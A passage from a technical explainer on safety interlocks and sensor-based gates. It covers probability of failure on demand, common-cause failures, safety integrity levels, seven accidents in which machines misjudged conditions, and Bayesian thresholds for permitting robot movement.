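The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure, but HSE lists reasons why it may not. For example, testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, and technicians cannot test some components in the usual way while the plant is running. Technicians test a shutdown valve by closing it, but this doesn't show whether the closed valve leaks inside. In the 61508 Association's example, leaks make up 15% of valve failures, so the test can find only the other 85%. The leaks persist until someone restores the valve to new condition.

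The complete pipeline system has three pressure sensors, a logic unit and two valves. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises from 0.0014 with perfect tests to 0.0034 with realistic ones. The valves account for 80% of the 0.0034, so better sensors would hardly improve it.

### Common-cause failures

A second sensor at the rear entrance should make the interlock much safer. Suppose either sensor can stop the arm on its own, an arrangement called "one-out-of-two". The interlock then fails only when both sensors have failed. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the probability in steps. One of the two sensors fails first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the failure stays hidden for T/2 on average. The other sensor has to fail during that time, at a rate of λ, and both then stay out of action for T/3 on average. Multiplying these gives:

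PFD ≈ 2λ × T/2 × λ × T/3 = (λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.00003

This is a third more than the square of the single-sensor figure, because both sensors' failure probabilities peak together, just before the yearly test. It is still about 170 times lower than the figure for one sensor.

The improvement depends on the two sensors failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both. Engineers usually model this with a factor β (beta), the share of each sensor's failures that also affect the other. The shared failures act like those of a single sensor with a failure rate of βλ. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives a short version of the resulting formula, in which PFD₁ is the figure for one sensor:

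PFD ≈ 4/3 × PFD₁² + β × PFD₁

If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the result is about 0.00024 (0.00003 + 0.00022, with each term rounded). That is nearly ten times the figure for independent sensors, and shared failures account for about nine tenths of the total. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would not help much, because the shared 0.00022 would remain.

Five per cent may also be too low. An earlier handbook from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Hauge and colleagues work, gave 6% or 7% for the main groups of sensors. Hauge and colleagues suggested 15% based on the maintenance records, which raises the PFD of the two sensors to 0.00068.

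Many of the shared causes were ordinary mistakes. Someone had set the measuring range of three pressure sensors backwards. Four flame detectors failed because staff at two facilities did not understand the switches that set the detectors' range. Nine level sensors used a measuring principle that did not suit their tanks. In another case, four gas detectors froze without raising an alarm. Staff noticed only by chance, and the researchers never learned why the detectors froze.

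Testing can itself cause several sensors to fail together. A mistake in one test procedure left a gas detector wrongly calibrated, and possibly about ten others. If the same technician calibrates both sensors at the rear entrance on the same day, one misunderstanding can disable both. HSE's advice on avoiding common causes of failure includes separate maintenance and test procedures, different technologies, separate power supplies and physical distance between components.

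Estimates of β are rough. Hauge and colleagues found only a few common-cause events for each type of sensor, and none at some installations. They often had to judge the cause from a brief maintenance note. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves, while the 2021 handbook by Ottermo and colleagues, which draws on the Hauge study, uses 8%.

The failure rates are uncertain too. In Ottermo and colleagues' data, the rate of dangerous undetected failures in shutdown valves ranged from 1.1 to 6.9 per million hours across ten facilities. A designer who uses the average of 2.3 could therefore underestimate the PFD at one of these facilities by a factor of three. This is a good reason to keep collecting failure data after installation.

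### Two-out-of-three voting

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can also stop the arm for no reason, so the number of false stops nearly doubles. A two-out-of-three arrangement avoids this by stopping the arm only when at least two of its three sensors signal a stop. A single faulty sensor can then neither stop the arm by itself nor prevent the other two from stopping it. Aircraft designers use the same principle when they compare the outputs of three identical units.

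If sensors fail independently, the PFD of this arrangement is (λT)², three times that of one-out-of-two, because any of three pairs of sensors could fail together. The following table compares the arrangements. Its last column is based on the assumptions that safe failures also occur once per million hours, that 5% of them have a shared cause, and that technicians repair a failed sensor within a day.

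| Arrangement | PFD, independent failures | PFD, 5% shared | False stops per year in 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.9 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00003 | 0.00024 | 1.7 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00008 | 0.00030 | 0.04 |

With shared failures included, two-out-of-three is only slightly worse than one-out-of-two at preventing false permits, and it causes about forty times fewer false stops. Since needless stops tempt workers to defeat an interlock, the third sensor can make the cell safer in practice. However, this comparison somewhat understates the PFD of two-out-of-three, because a shared cause has more opportunities to disable at least two sensors when there are three. IEC 61508 therefore multiplies β by 1.5 for this arrangement, which raises its PFD to 0.00041.

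Two sensors that must both signal a stop ("two-out-of-two") would also cause few false stops. But a failure of either sensor would disable the interlock, so the PFD would be about 0.0088, twice that of a single sensor.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 expresses how reliable a safety function must be as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that rarely have to act, each level corresponds to a range of PFD:

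| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Designers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by analyzing the risk. The single sensor at the rear entrance falls in the SIL 2 range. Two sensors in a one-out-of-two arrangement would reach the SIL 4 range if they were independent, but with 5% of their failures shared, they reach only SIL 3.

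The level applies to the whole safety function, so designers add up the figures for the sensors, the logic and the actuators. In the 61508 Association's pipeline example, the pressure sensors alone are in the SIL 3 range, but the complete function is in the SIL 2 range because of its valves.

A system needs more than a low enough PFD to achieve a SIL. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that the standard also sets requirements for hardware fault tolerance, staff competence and the development process. One purpose of these requirements is to prevent systematic faults, such as errors in a specification or a program. Random hardware faults appear at some rate as components age or break, whereas a programming error is in every copy of the software from the start and takes effect whenever the right circumstances occur, so two channels that run the same program both contain it. Lundteigen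 notes that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults.

### When a working sensor misses a person

Suppose a camera replaces the distance sensors at the rear entrance. One evening the low sun shines into the lens, and the software misses a person walking in. Every component is working as designed, so the diagnostics report no fault, and a proof test at noon, without the glare, would find nothing to repair. IEC defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and an error as a discrepancy between a measured value and the true one. By these definitions, the missed detection is an error but not a failure.

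The PFD formula does not include such errors, even though they can be far more common than hardware failures. For example, the sun might dazzle the camera 2% of the time, making it miss half of the people who walk in then. If the camera misses one in 10,000 the rest of the time, it misses about 1% of people overall, roughly forty times the PFD of 0.00024 for two sensors with shared failures.

Two cameras would miss far more than the one person in 10,000 that squaring this 1% gives, because both face the same sun. Even if each missed half of the people independently of the other during glare, both would miss a quarter of them, or 0.5% overall. Two identical cameras side by side, running the same software, would probably miss mostly the same people, so the second would add almost nothing. A designer could describe this as a β of nearly 100%, but no handbook lists a failure rate to use with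 it, because the rate depends on which way the window faces, the season and people's clothing.

Simple sensors have the same limitation when they measure a poor proxy. For example, a chemical reactor may need constant stirring to stay cool, but a sensor that measures the speed of the stirrer's shaft will still give the correct speed after the blades have fallen off. HSE therefore recommends measuring the torque on the stirrer, which shows whether it is still pushing against the liquid.

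The car industry has a separate standard for hazards of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete, for example if nobody considered that a person might be lying on the road, or because performance is inadequate, as with the camera in glare. It gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring during use, and a framework for arguing that the remaining risk is reasonable. ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, which deals with faults in hardware and software.

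A component can need little attention under one of these standards and a great deal under the other. A functional safety analysis rates a component "QM" when ordinary quality management is enough, but this rating only reflects what happens when the component breaks down, not how often it misjudges a scene while working. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that developers still often assume QM components cannot cause SOTIF hazards either, and so leave AI components with this rating out of rigorous safety evaluation.

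For machinery, the closest equivalent is IEC TS 62998, a series on safety-related sensors that protect people. In its first part, published in 2019, IEC explains that older sensor standards cover particular technologies, typical indoor conditions and the detection of adults' body parts. General functional safety standards apply to any sensor but give too little guidance on whether it can detect the specified object in particular surroundings. IEC TS 62998 is meant to fill this gap for newer technologies, such as radar, and for outdoor use. It remains a technical specification, which IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or a full standard cannot get enough support.

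The specification requires manufacturers to consider which objects the sensor must detect and how the environment affects detection. It includes data on children's body sizes and notes that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. It limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection. A sensor can also report a confidence level with its result, which gives the gate more information than "true" or "false" alone.

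However, the specification defines detection capability only "within the limits of use" that the manufacturer states. If the manual excludes direct sunlight, missing a person at sunset does not count as a loss of detection capability. The company that installs the camera then has to keep the sun out of the lens or choose another sensor.

Combining different sensor technologies protects against glare better than adding a second camera. A radar works just as well in bright sunlight, although it may have trouble distinguishing a person from the metal shelving behind them. The third part of the series (2023) gives guidance on such interference from surrounding objects. If either sensor can stop the arm, the radar can still do so when glare affects the camera at sunset, but there will be more false blocks. Designers can also weigh the two readings against each other using Bayes' rule.

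In either case, they have to do a new assessment of the combined system. IEC TS 62998 has separate requirements for the limits of use and detection capability of combined sensors, because both sensors may still perform badly in some places or conditions. A person standing against the shelving at sunset could be invisible to both the camera and the radar.

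## What happened in accidents where a machine misjudged a condition?

In each of the seven accidents below, a machine or its operators acted on a false statement about the world, or a machine failed to act on a true one. The errors came from how software or people interpreted signals, and often from decisions made years earlier. A broken sensor alone does not explain any of the accidents.

### "On the ground" at Warsaw, 1993

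On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the landing second by second from the flight recorders.

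Besides wheel brakes, the A320 has two devices for slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the software permits them only when the aircraft is on the ground. It judged that condition from the landing gear:

```
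spoilers permitted if:
  both main struts are compressed (at least 6,300 kg on each)
  or the wheels on both main gears turn faster than 72 knots
reversers permitted if:
  both main struts are compressed
```

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had also shifted to an 18-knot tailwind, above the 10-knot limit. The tower's wind data lagged behind the change, but the cockpit displays showed it.

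The pilots banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. At that speed the wings still produced too much lift for the left strut to compress. The software registered the left gear's touchdown nine seconds and 755 m later, and only then permitted the spoilers and reversers, with 1,275 m of runway left.

This was a false block. The rule was partly circular, because the spoilers put weight on the wheels and the software required weight on the wheels before permitting the spoilers. The wheel-speed alternative didn't help, because it also needed both gears, and tyres on a wet runway can slide on a film of water instead of spinning up. The crew could not override the logic.

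The aircraft would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop at its average rate of braking. It covered more than twice that distance during the nine seconds, so the accident could well have been prevented if the logic had permitted braking sooner. So could a slower approach, an earlier touchdown or a second landing attempt have prevented it. The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. It listed two influences on their actions, the braking logic and a manual that did not explain how much extra runway a fast landing needs. It recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

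### A propeller stop that released in the air, 2002

An override leaves the judgement to the pilots, who can also get it wrong. The Fokker 50, a twin-propeller airliner, had one stop that pilots could lift by hand and a second that released automatically. Neither prevented the crash of Luxair flight 9642 on 6 November 2002, which killed 20 of the 22 people on board. These details come from Administration des Enquêtes Techniques' *Accident on 6 November 2002 in Luxembourg to the Luxair Fokker 27* (2009), the revised report by Luxembourg's accident investigators.

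In flight, the Fokker's propeller blades are angled at roughly 15 to 45 degrees. After landing, the pilots can pull the power levers back past the "flight idle" position, which flattens the blades and then reverses them to minus 17 degrees to brake the aircraft. Doing this in the air can cause a loss of control from which the crew may not recover. The second stop, an electrically operated latch on each engine, was therefore meant to release only on the ground. Either of two signals could release it: compression of at least one main strut, or a wheel speed above 17 knots on both main gears.

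The wheel-speed signals passed through the antiskid unit, which keeps the brakes from locking the wheels. The unit powered up when the landing gear started to come down, and as it did, it sent out a false "wheels turning" pulse. On the test bench, with relays connected as in the aircraft, the pulse lasted about 36 milliseconds. The next relay in the chain needed only 20 milliseconds. If both channels of the unit received power within about 20 milliseconds of each other, the stops stayed released for 16 seconds. Requiring a signal from both gears did not protect against this common-cause failure, because one unit produced the false pulse for both.

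Flight 9642 was approaching Luxembourg in fog, with visibility below the crew's minimum. The captain had just announced that they would abandon the approach when the controller reported visibility of 300 m, exactly the minimum. He decided to continue, but by then the aircraft was 300 feet above the correct descent path. To lose height without gaining speed, he pulled the power levers to flight idle, lifted the hand-operated stop and held the levers against a second stop. The flight manual prohibited selecting the ground range in the air.

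Sixteen seconds after the captain lifted the first stop, the landing gear started down, and the second stop most probably released. He may then have pulled the levers further back without meaning to. Three seconds later both propellers were in reverse. The release was a false permit, although it would have done no harm if the levers had been in a normal position.

Fokker had known about the pulse since 1988, when an airline discovered it during maintenance. Fokker considered an accident unlikely because several things had to coincide: the gear had to come down, the two channels had to power up almost together, the levers had to be behind flight idle, and a pilot had to keep pulling them during the next 16 seconds. But these conditions are not independent. The gear comes down on every flight, and a crew that is too high or too fast has a reason to pull the levers back at about the same time.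 Several airlines had told Fokker that pilots occasionally lifted the first stop in flight.

In 1992, the antiskid unit's manufacturer offered an optional modification consisting of one capacitor and one diode for each wheel's circuit board. Luxair's unit went back for repair a couple of times, but the airline never asked for the modification. In December 1994, Luxair received a letter from Fokker explaining the problem, but the investigators found no sign that its contents had been included in the pilots' documents or briefings.

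Luxembourg made the modification mandatory within a month of the accident, and the Dutch authorities required an improved version in 2003. In February 2004, a Kish Airlines Fokker 50 with an unmodified unit crashed on approach to Sharjah after a pilot moved the levers into the ground range. Fokker's successor company later added crew warnings for when the stop's protection is reduced or someone tries to select the ground range in flight. A European design rule revised in 2003 requires a way to prevent pilots from selecting the ground range in flight, even intentionally.

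### A stored signal on Mars Polar Lander, 1999

A pulse of similar length probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The lander had to shut down its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, because continued thrust could tip it over. It detected touchdown with a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and counted two consecutive "contact" readings from any one leg as a landing.

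The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 m, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, the movement made the sensors signal contact for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two consecutive readings. Engineers knew that the sensors did this, and they had intended the software to disregard them until the radar measured an altitude of 40 m. But the software began sampling long before that and stored what it found. In simplified form, it did this for each leg:

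```
every 10 milliseconds:
  touched = false      <- missing on Mars Polar Lander
  if this reading and the previous one both show contact:
      touched = true
  if touched, and the sensor is healthy, and 40 m has been reached:
      stop the engines
```

Without the first line, `touched` stayed true after the pulse had ended. About a minute later, at 40 m, a separate routine checked the sensors for faults. It used only the latest readings, which correctly showed no contact, so it marked the sensor as healthy. All three conditions for stopping the engines were then true. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 22 m/s (80 km/h).

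This false permit is only a probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission for NASA, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) says that other failures "cannot positively be ruled out" but that there is little doubt about this one. The best evidence comes from two tests with the next lander in the series at Mars-like temperatures. One leg in the first test and two in the second produced pulses that would have stopped the engines.

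Engineers missed several chances to catch the error. The system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data at high altitude, but the software specification omitted this rule, so nobody tested for it. Engineers saw the pulse in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, a team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A year after that, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a mistake in a wiring diagram kept the signals from reaching the computer. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not repeat the unfolding test.

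The engineers had also tested a sensor stuck permanently at "contact", and the software correctly rejected it. JPL reports that this test gave them some confidence in the code, although the case that mattered was a brief false signal.

The project was also short of money, with about half the budget of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier low-cost lander. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported an outside panel's estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%.

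A simulated descent during testing of the next lander revealed the flaw. An engineer pressed the touchdown button too early and released it, and later in the descent the engines stopped too soon. Adding the missing line of code fixed the problem for that lander.

### Two landers with the wrong altitude, 2016 and 2023

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. It was supposed to drop its parachute and fire its thrusters close to the ground, then switch to its surface programme. Each step depended on an altitude that the software computed from a radar and a motion sensor.

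The Schiaparelli lander's parachute opened normally at 12 km and its radar worked, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). But the lander then began to rotate unexpectedly fast. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the rotation exceeded the motion sensor's range, so the sensor's output stuck at its maximum. This saturation lasted about one second, longer than expected (Lakdawalla, 2016), and left the software with a large error in its estimate of the lander's orientation.

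An orientation error can ruin a correct radar reading. The radar measures distance along its beam, and the software has to convert this into height. For a beam that points straight down when the lander is upright, the conversion is:

height = distance × cos(tilt)

If the software wrongly calculates that the lander has tipped past the horizontal, the cosine of the tilt angle is negative, and so is the computed height. Schiaparelli's software computed an altitude below the surface of Mars. It then released the parachute, fired the thrusters briefly and activated the systems meant for use after landing. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, according to an ESA statement quoted in Main Engine Cut Off's *Saturated IMU Blamed for Schiaparelli Crash* (2016).

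All of these steps were false permits based on one impossible number, an error that a simple integrity check can catch. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* puts the impact speed at about 150 m/s and reports the inquiry's view that the lander could still have survived the sensor problem if the software had included other checks. The inquiry also blamed insufficient modelling of how the parachute would behave. David's *Europe's Crash-Landing on Mars* adds that the inquiry found failings in how subcontractors were managed and hardware was accepted, and made specific recommendations for the next lander in the programme.

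A check on altitude readings caused the crash of Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace. To guard against a faulty altimeter, the software rejected any reading that differed too much from its own altitude estimate. In April 2023, on the way to its landing site, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The altimeter correctly measured the sudden increase in height, but the software classified the reading as a fault and continued without the altimeter.

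When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. The check had rejected a correct reading, so the software allowed the final, slow phase of the landing to begin far too high. The company had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Its remedy for the next mission was to revise the software and simulate a wider range of conditions.

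A limit on plausible readings is itself a threshold, so setting it involves a trade-off between rejecting correct readings and accepting false ones. Hakuto-R's limit would have been harmless over flat ground.

### A light that showed a command, 1979

In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the operators judged the condition themselves. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, so cooling water kept escaping.

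The operators needed to know whether the valve was closed. A light in the control room went out when the control system cut the power that held the valve open. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve. The command and the valve's position match whenever the valve works properly, which is presumably why it seemed reasonable to use one as a sign of the other.

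A second proxy misled the operators. They judged the amount of water in the reactor from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that regulates the pressure. Steam forming elsewhere in the system kept that level high even though the reactor was losing water. Believing there was too much water, the operators cut back the emergency cooling. In interlock terms this was a false permit, because reducing the cooling is safe only when the reactor has enough water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve behind it. About half of the reactor core melted.

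The high temperature in the valve's discharge pipe should have alerted the operators to the open valve, but they attributed it to a leak they already knew about. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the operators' training, the control room and how the industry passed on its experience. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made a similar mistake, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install an indicator driven by the valve's actual position or by the flow through it.

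### A collision that software put in the wrong class, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

Pulling over after a collision makes sense if the car would otherwise block traffic and nobody is in contact with it. Cruise's software had no check for whether anyone was under the car. It chose its response based on the type of collision and classified this one as a side impact, so it gave a false permit to pull over. The right response to a frontal impact with a pedestrian would have been to stay where it was.

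One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software failed to identify them as part of a person under the car. A human driver might not have seen her either, but would have known that a pedestrian had just disappeared in front of the bonnet.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state's motor vehicle department concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. An outside review commissioned by Cruise found serious failings in how its managers dealt with regulators.

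### Comparing the seven accidents

In all seven cases, some signal already available to the machine or its operators disagreed with the statement they relied on:

| Accident | Statement relied on | Basis for it | Error | Signal that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | "Not on the ground" | Load on both struts, speed of both sets of wheels | False block | Right strut compressed, radio altitude zero |
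| Luxair | "On the ground" | Wheel-speed signals | False permit | Both struts extended |
| Mars Polar Lander | "Touched down" | Stored reading from a leg | False permit (probable) | Radar altitude of 40 m |
| Schiaparelli | "At or below the surface" | Computed altitude | False permit | Radar distance of several kilometres |
| Hakuto-R | "Close to the surface" | Estimated altitude | False permit | Altimeter |
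| Three Mile Island | "Valve closed" | Light showing the command | False permit | Heat in the discharge pipe |
| Cruise | "Side impact" | Collision classifier | False permit | Legs visible to a camera |

Requiring all of a gate's signals to agree would have stopped the false permits at Luxair and on Mars Polar Lander, but at Warsaw, requiring the left and right struts to agree delayed the braking. The Fokker's logic, which accepted a single compressed strut, would have released its stop there when the right wheels first touched down. "On the ground" needs a stricter test when the danger is acting too early than when it is acting too late, and for thrust reversers both dangers are serious.

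Timing matters as much as agreement, because a brief sensor error can have effects after it ends. The Luxair pulse lasted about 36 milliseconds and could release the stops for 16 seconds. On Mars Polar Lander, a pulse of at most 33 milliseconds probably took effect a minute later, and Schiaparelli's orientation error outlasted the one second of saturation that caused it. Engineers often deal with such pulses by ignoring any signal that doesn't persist. A delay of a tenth of a second would have been acceptable on the Fokker, whose pilots can wait that long for reverse pitch after landing. It would have been too slow for Mars Polar Lander, which had a limit of 50 milliseconds. The remedy there was to discard the old value before each new reading.

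In at least three of the cases, someone had seen the problem before the accident. Fokker knew about the false pulse 14 years before the Luxair accident, engineers had recorded the leg signal about 18 months before the lander's launch, and an incident at Davis-Besse had shown how a stuck relief valve could mislead operators. In each case, the people who wrote the software or operated the machine either did not have this knowledge or did not act on it.

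### Why accident reports do not give error rates

Accident investigations are good evidence of how a machine misjudged a condition, because investigators can combine recordings with tests on the actual parts, as they did in Luxembourg with the antiskid unit. A mechanism found in one machine usually exists in every machine of the same design. Investigations are much weaker evidence of how often an interlock misjudges a condition, because they begin with cases where a misjudgement did serious harm.

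The Fokker pulse appeared every time the investigators powered up the unmodified unit on the bench, so the stops may have released on many ordinary flights. Nobody would have noticed as long as the levers stayed in the flight range. The accident count reflects how often a false permit coincided with a pilot's prohibited action, so it is a poor measure of how often false permits occurred.

How often pilots moved the levers behind flight idle during an approach is just as hard to measure. The flight recorder held data from 19 approaches. On those where the engines were at flight idle, their speed was normal for that setting, which suggests that the levers had not gone further back. The Administration des Enquêtes Techniques could not determine whether the captain's action was a common practice or an isolated reaction. Nineteen approaches are too few to tell, because even if all of them had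 been informative, a habit present in 15% of approaches would have had about a 5% chance of appearing in none of them (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Most false blocks only stop the machine and annoy the operator, and no commission investigates them, so they may be common even though only one of the seven accidents involved one. To estimate either rate, a company has to record the gate's verdicts during normal operation and check a sample of them against the actual conditions, including the many times a wrong verdict did no damage.

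## When is an uncertain estimate good enough to permit an action?

A company that has checked a sample of its gate's verdicts knows roughly how often its detector errs, and can work out from this how far to trust a single reading. Suppose the camera system in the robot cell misses 5% of people and raises a false alarm for 2% of empty scenes, and someone is in the zone 1% of the time. A million checks would on average give these results:

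| | Reading "person" | Reading "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the zone (10,000 checks) | 9,500 | 500 |
| Zone empty (990,000 checks) | 19,800 | 970,200 |

Of the 970,700 "clear" readings, 500 are wrong, so after one such reading the chance that someone is in the zone is about 0.05%. This is far below the 5% miss rate because the zone is usually empty. For the same reason, only about a third of the "person" readings are correct.

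The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(person | "clear") = P("clear" | person) × P(person) / P("clear") = 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.9707 ≈ 0.0005

The result depends on how often the cell's zone is occupied, as well as on the detector. If someone were in the zone 20% of the time, the same reading from the same camera would leave about a 1.3% chance that someone was there.

### Updating a belief

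The probabilities of "person" and "no person" together make up a very simple belief. A robot's belief usually covers many more states, such as all the places where a cup might be. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2013), in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, divide a robot's control system into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a controller, which chooses actions based on it. The standard method of state estimation, the Bayes filter, repeats three steps:

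1. Predict how the world may have changed since the last reading, including through the robot's own actions.
2. Observe, by taking a new reading.
3. Update the belief. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability of getting this reading in that state, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The belief usually becomes less certain after a prediction and more certain after a reading. The filter doesn't need to store old readings, because the current belief already reflects them. If the camera immediately takes a second picture and the reading is again "clear", the update starts from 0.05% instead of 1% and ends at about 0.003%, provided the errors in the two pictures are independent.

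### A threshold based on costs

The gate still needs a limit below which it permits the movement. Let *p* be the chance that someone is in the zone, *H* the cost of moving the arm when someone is there, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Permitting has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Permitting is the cheaper choice when

*p* < *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm is 10,000 times worse than a needless stop, the limit on the chance of harm is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. One "clear" reading leaves a 0.05% chance, so the gate blocks the action. A second, independent "clear" reading lowers the chance to 0.003%, so the gate permits it.

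*Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC* models the scheduling of work shared by people and robots. In its model, a robot pauses whenever the estimated probability of a collision reaches a preset limit, and resumes when the probability falls below that limit. Because people's movements are partly random, nobody can predict the length of these pauses when assigning tasks.

*H* is the hardest number to choose. If a needless stop costs €10, a ratio of 10,000 puts the harm at €100,000, which is very little for a death or a permanent injury. A ratio of a million would lower the limit to 0.0001%, and the gate would need four independent "clear" readings.

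Counting movements also suggests that 10,000 is too low. An arm that starts 1,000 times a day, each time with a 0.003% chance that someone is in the zone, will start with someone there about once a month. Not all of these false permits would injure anyone, but few factories would accept them. Functional safety standards instead first set the risk reduction that the whole safety function must achieve.

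### Repeated readings with a shared error

The figure of 0.003% is wrong if both pictures share a cause of error. If every miss happens because a pillar hides part of the floor, a person behind the pillar is also hidden in the second picture, and the chance stays at 0.05%. If the pillar causes only half of the misses, the second reading lowers the chance to about 0.03%, and further pictures from the same position hardly change it. Common-cause failures limit the benefit of redundant sensors in the same way.

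If a pillar hides a person from the camera, every picture taken from the same position will miss that person. A Bayes filter that treats the pictures as independent would still put the chance of a person being there below one in a billion after six "clear" pictures, which a camera can take in a fraction of a second. A picture from the other side of the pillar would provide more information than all the repeats.

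### Safety margins for measured quantities

Many preconditions compare a measurement with a limit. For example, a gate might allow the arm to move at full speed only if the nearest person is at least 1.5 m away. If the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a reading of 1.52 m is weak evidence that the condition holds. The gate should require a reading that exceeds the limit by several standard deviations:

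measured distance ≥ limit + *k* × standard deviation

With *k* = 1, someone standing just inside the limit would pass the test almost 16% of the time. With *k* = 3, which requires a reading of 1.65 m, they would pass 0.13% of the time. Reducing that to 0.01% requires a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations, or nearly 19 cm.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez represent uncertainty about an object's position as a "shadow", a volume that contains the whole object with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shadow shrinks as the robot locates the object more precisely. Their motion planner also treats any space the robot hasn't observed as an obstacle.

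Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the errors of four neural-network methods that locate a person with a depth camera. They put markers on a test subject and compared each method's results with those of a motion-capture system. Their upper estimate of the error in depth ranged from 15 cm for the best method to 40 cm for the worst.

These estimates are the average offset plus one standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in six errors would exceed them, so a safety margin should be wider. In certain poses, the system did not detect the person at all, and a margin cannot help there because there is no measured distance to apply it to.

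### Overconfident estimates

Probability thresholds work only if the probabilities are right. An estimator is calibrated if, for example, the statements it rates 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. It is overconfident if it is wrong more often than its probabilities imply. Suppose a network puts the chance that a person is present at 0.01%, but someone is there in 0.5% of such cases. If a gate relies on this network, the risk in those cases is fifty times what was intended.

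Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To calculate it, testers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) reports an error of 0.073 for a network that judges how objects on a table are arranged.

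An average gap of 7 percentage points may be tolerable for a threshold of 70%, but it is about 700 times the 0.01% limit for the robot arm. An average is also a poor guide to errors at the extreme probabilities that matter most to a safety gate. To show with 95% confidence that "clear" verdicts are wrong less than 0.01% of the time, a company would need about 30,000 independent verdicts without an error. Wu and Yu used about 10,000 predictions of all kinds from simulated scenes, and they warn that the calibration may not carry over to real cameras.

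Overconfidence can also keep a wrong estimate from being corrected. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's system discards a detection if the object's apparent position is very unlikely under the current belief. This protects the belief from stray readings, but if the belief is confident and wrong, the rule also discards the readings that would correct it. The Hakuto-R lander's software rejected a correct altimeter reading in a similar way.

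### Facts that go out of date

A correct reading also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose people enter the zone every 100 minutes on average and stay for one minute, which matches the figure of 1%. The chance that someone walks into the empty zone in any given second is about 0.017%. After two independent "clear" readings, the estimated chance that the zone is occupied is 0.003%. Without a new reading, it passes the 0.01% limit in less than half a second, so a permit based on those readings should expire by then.

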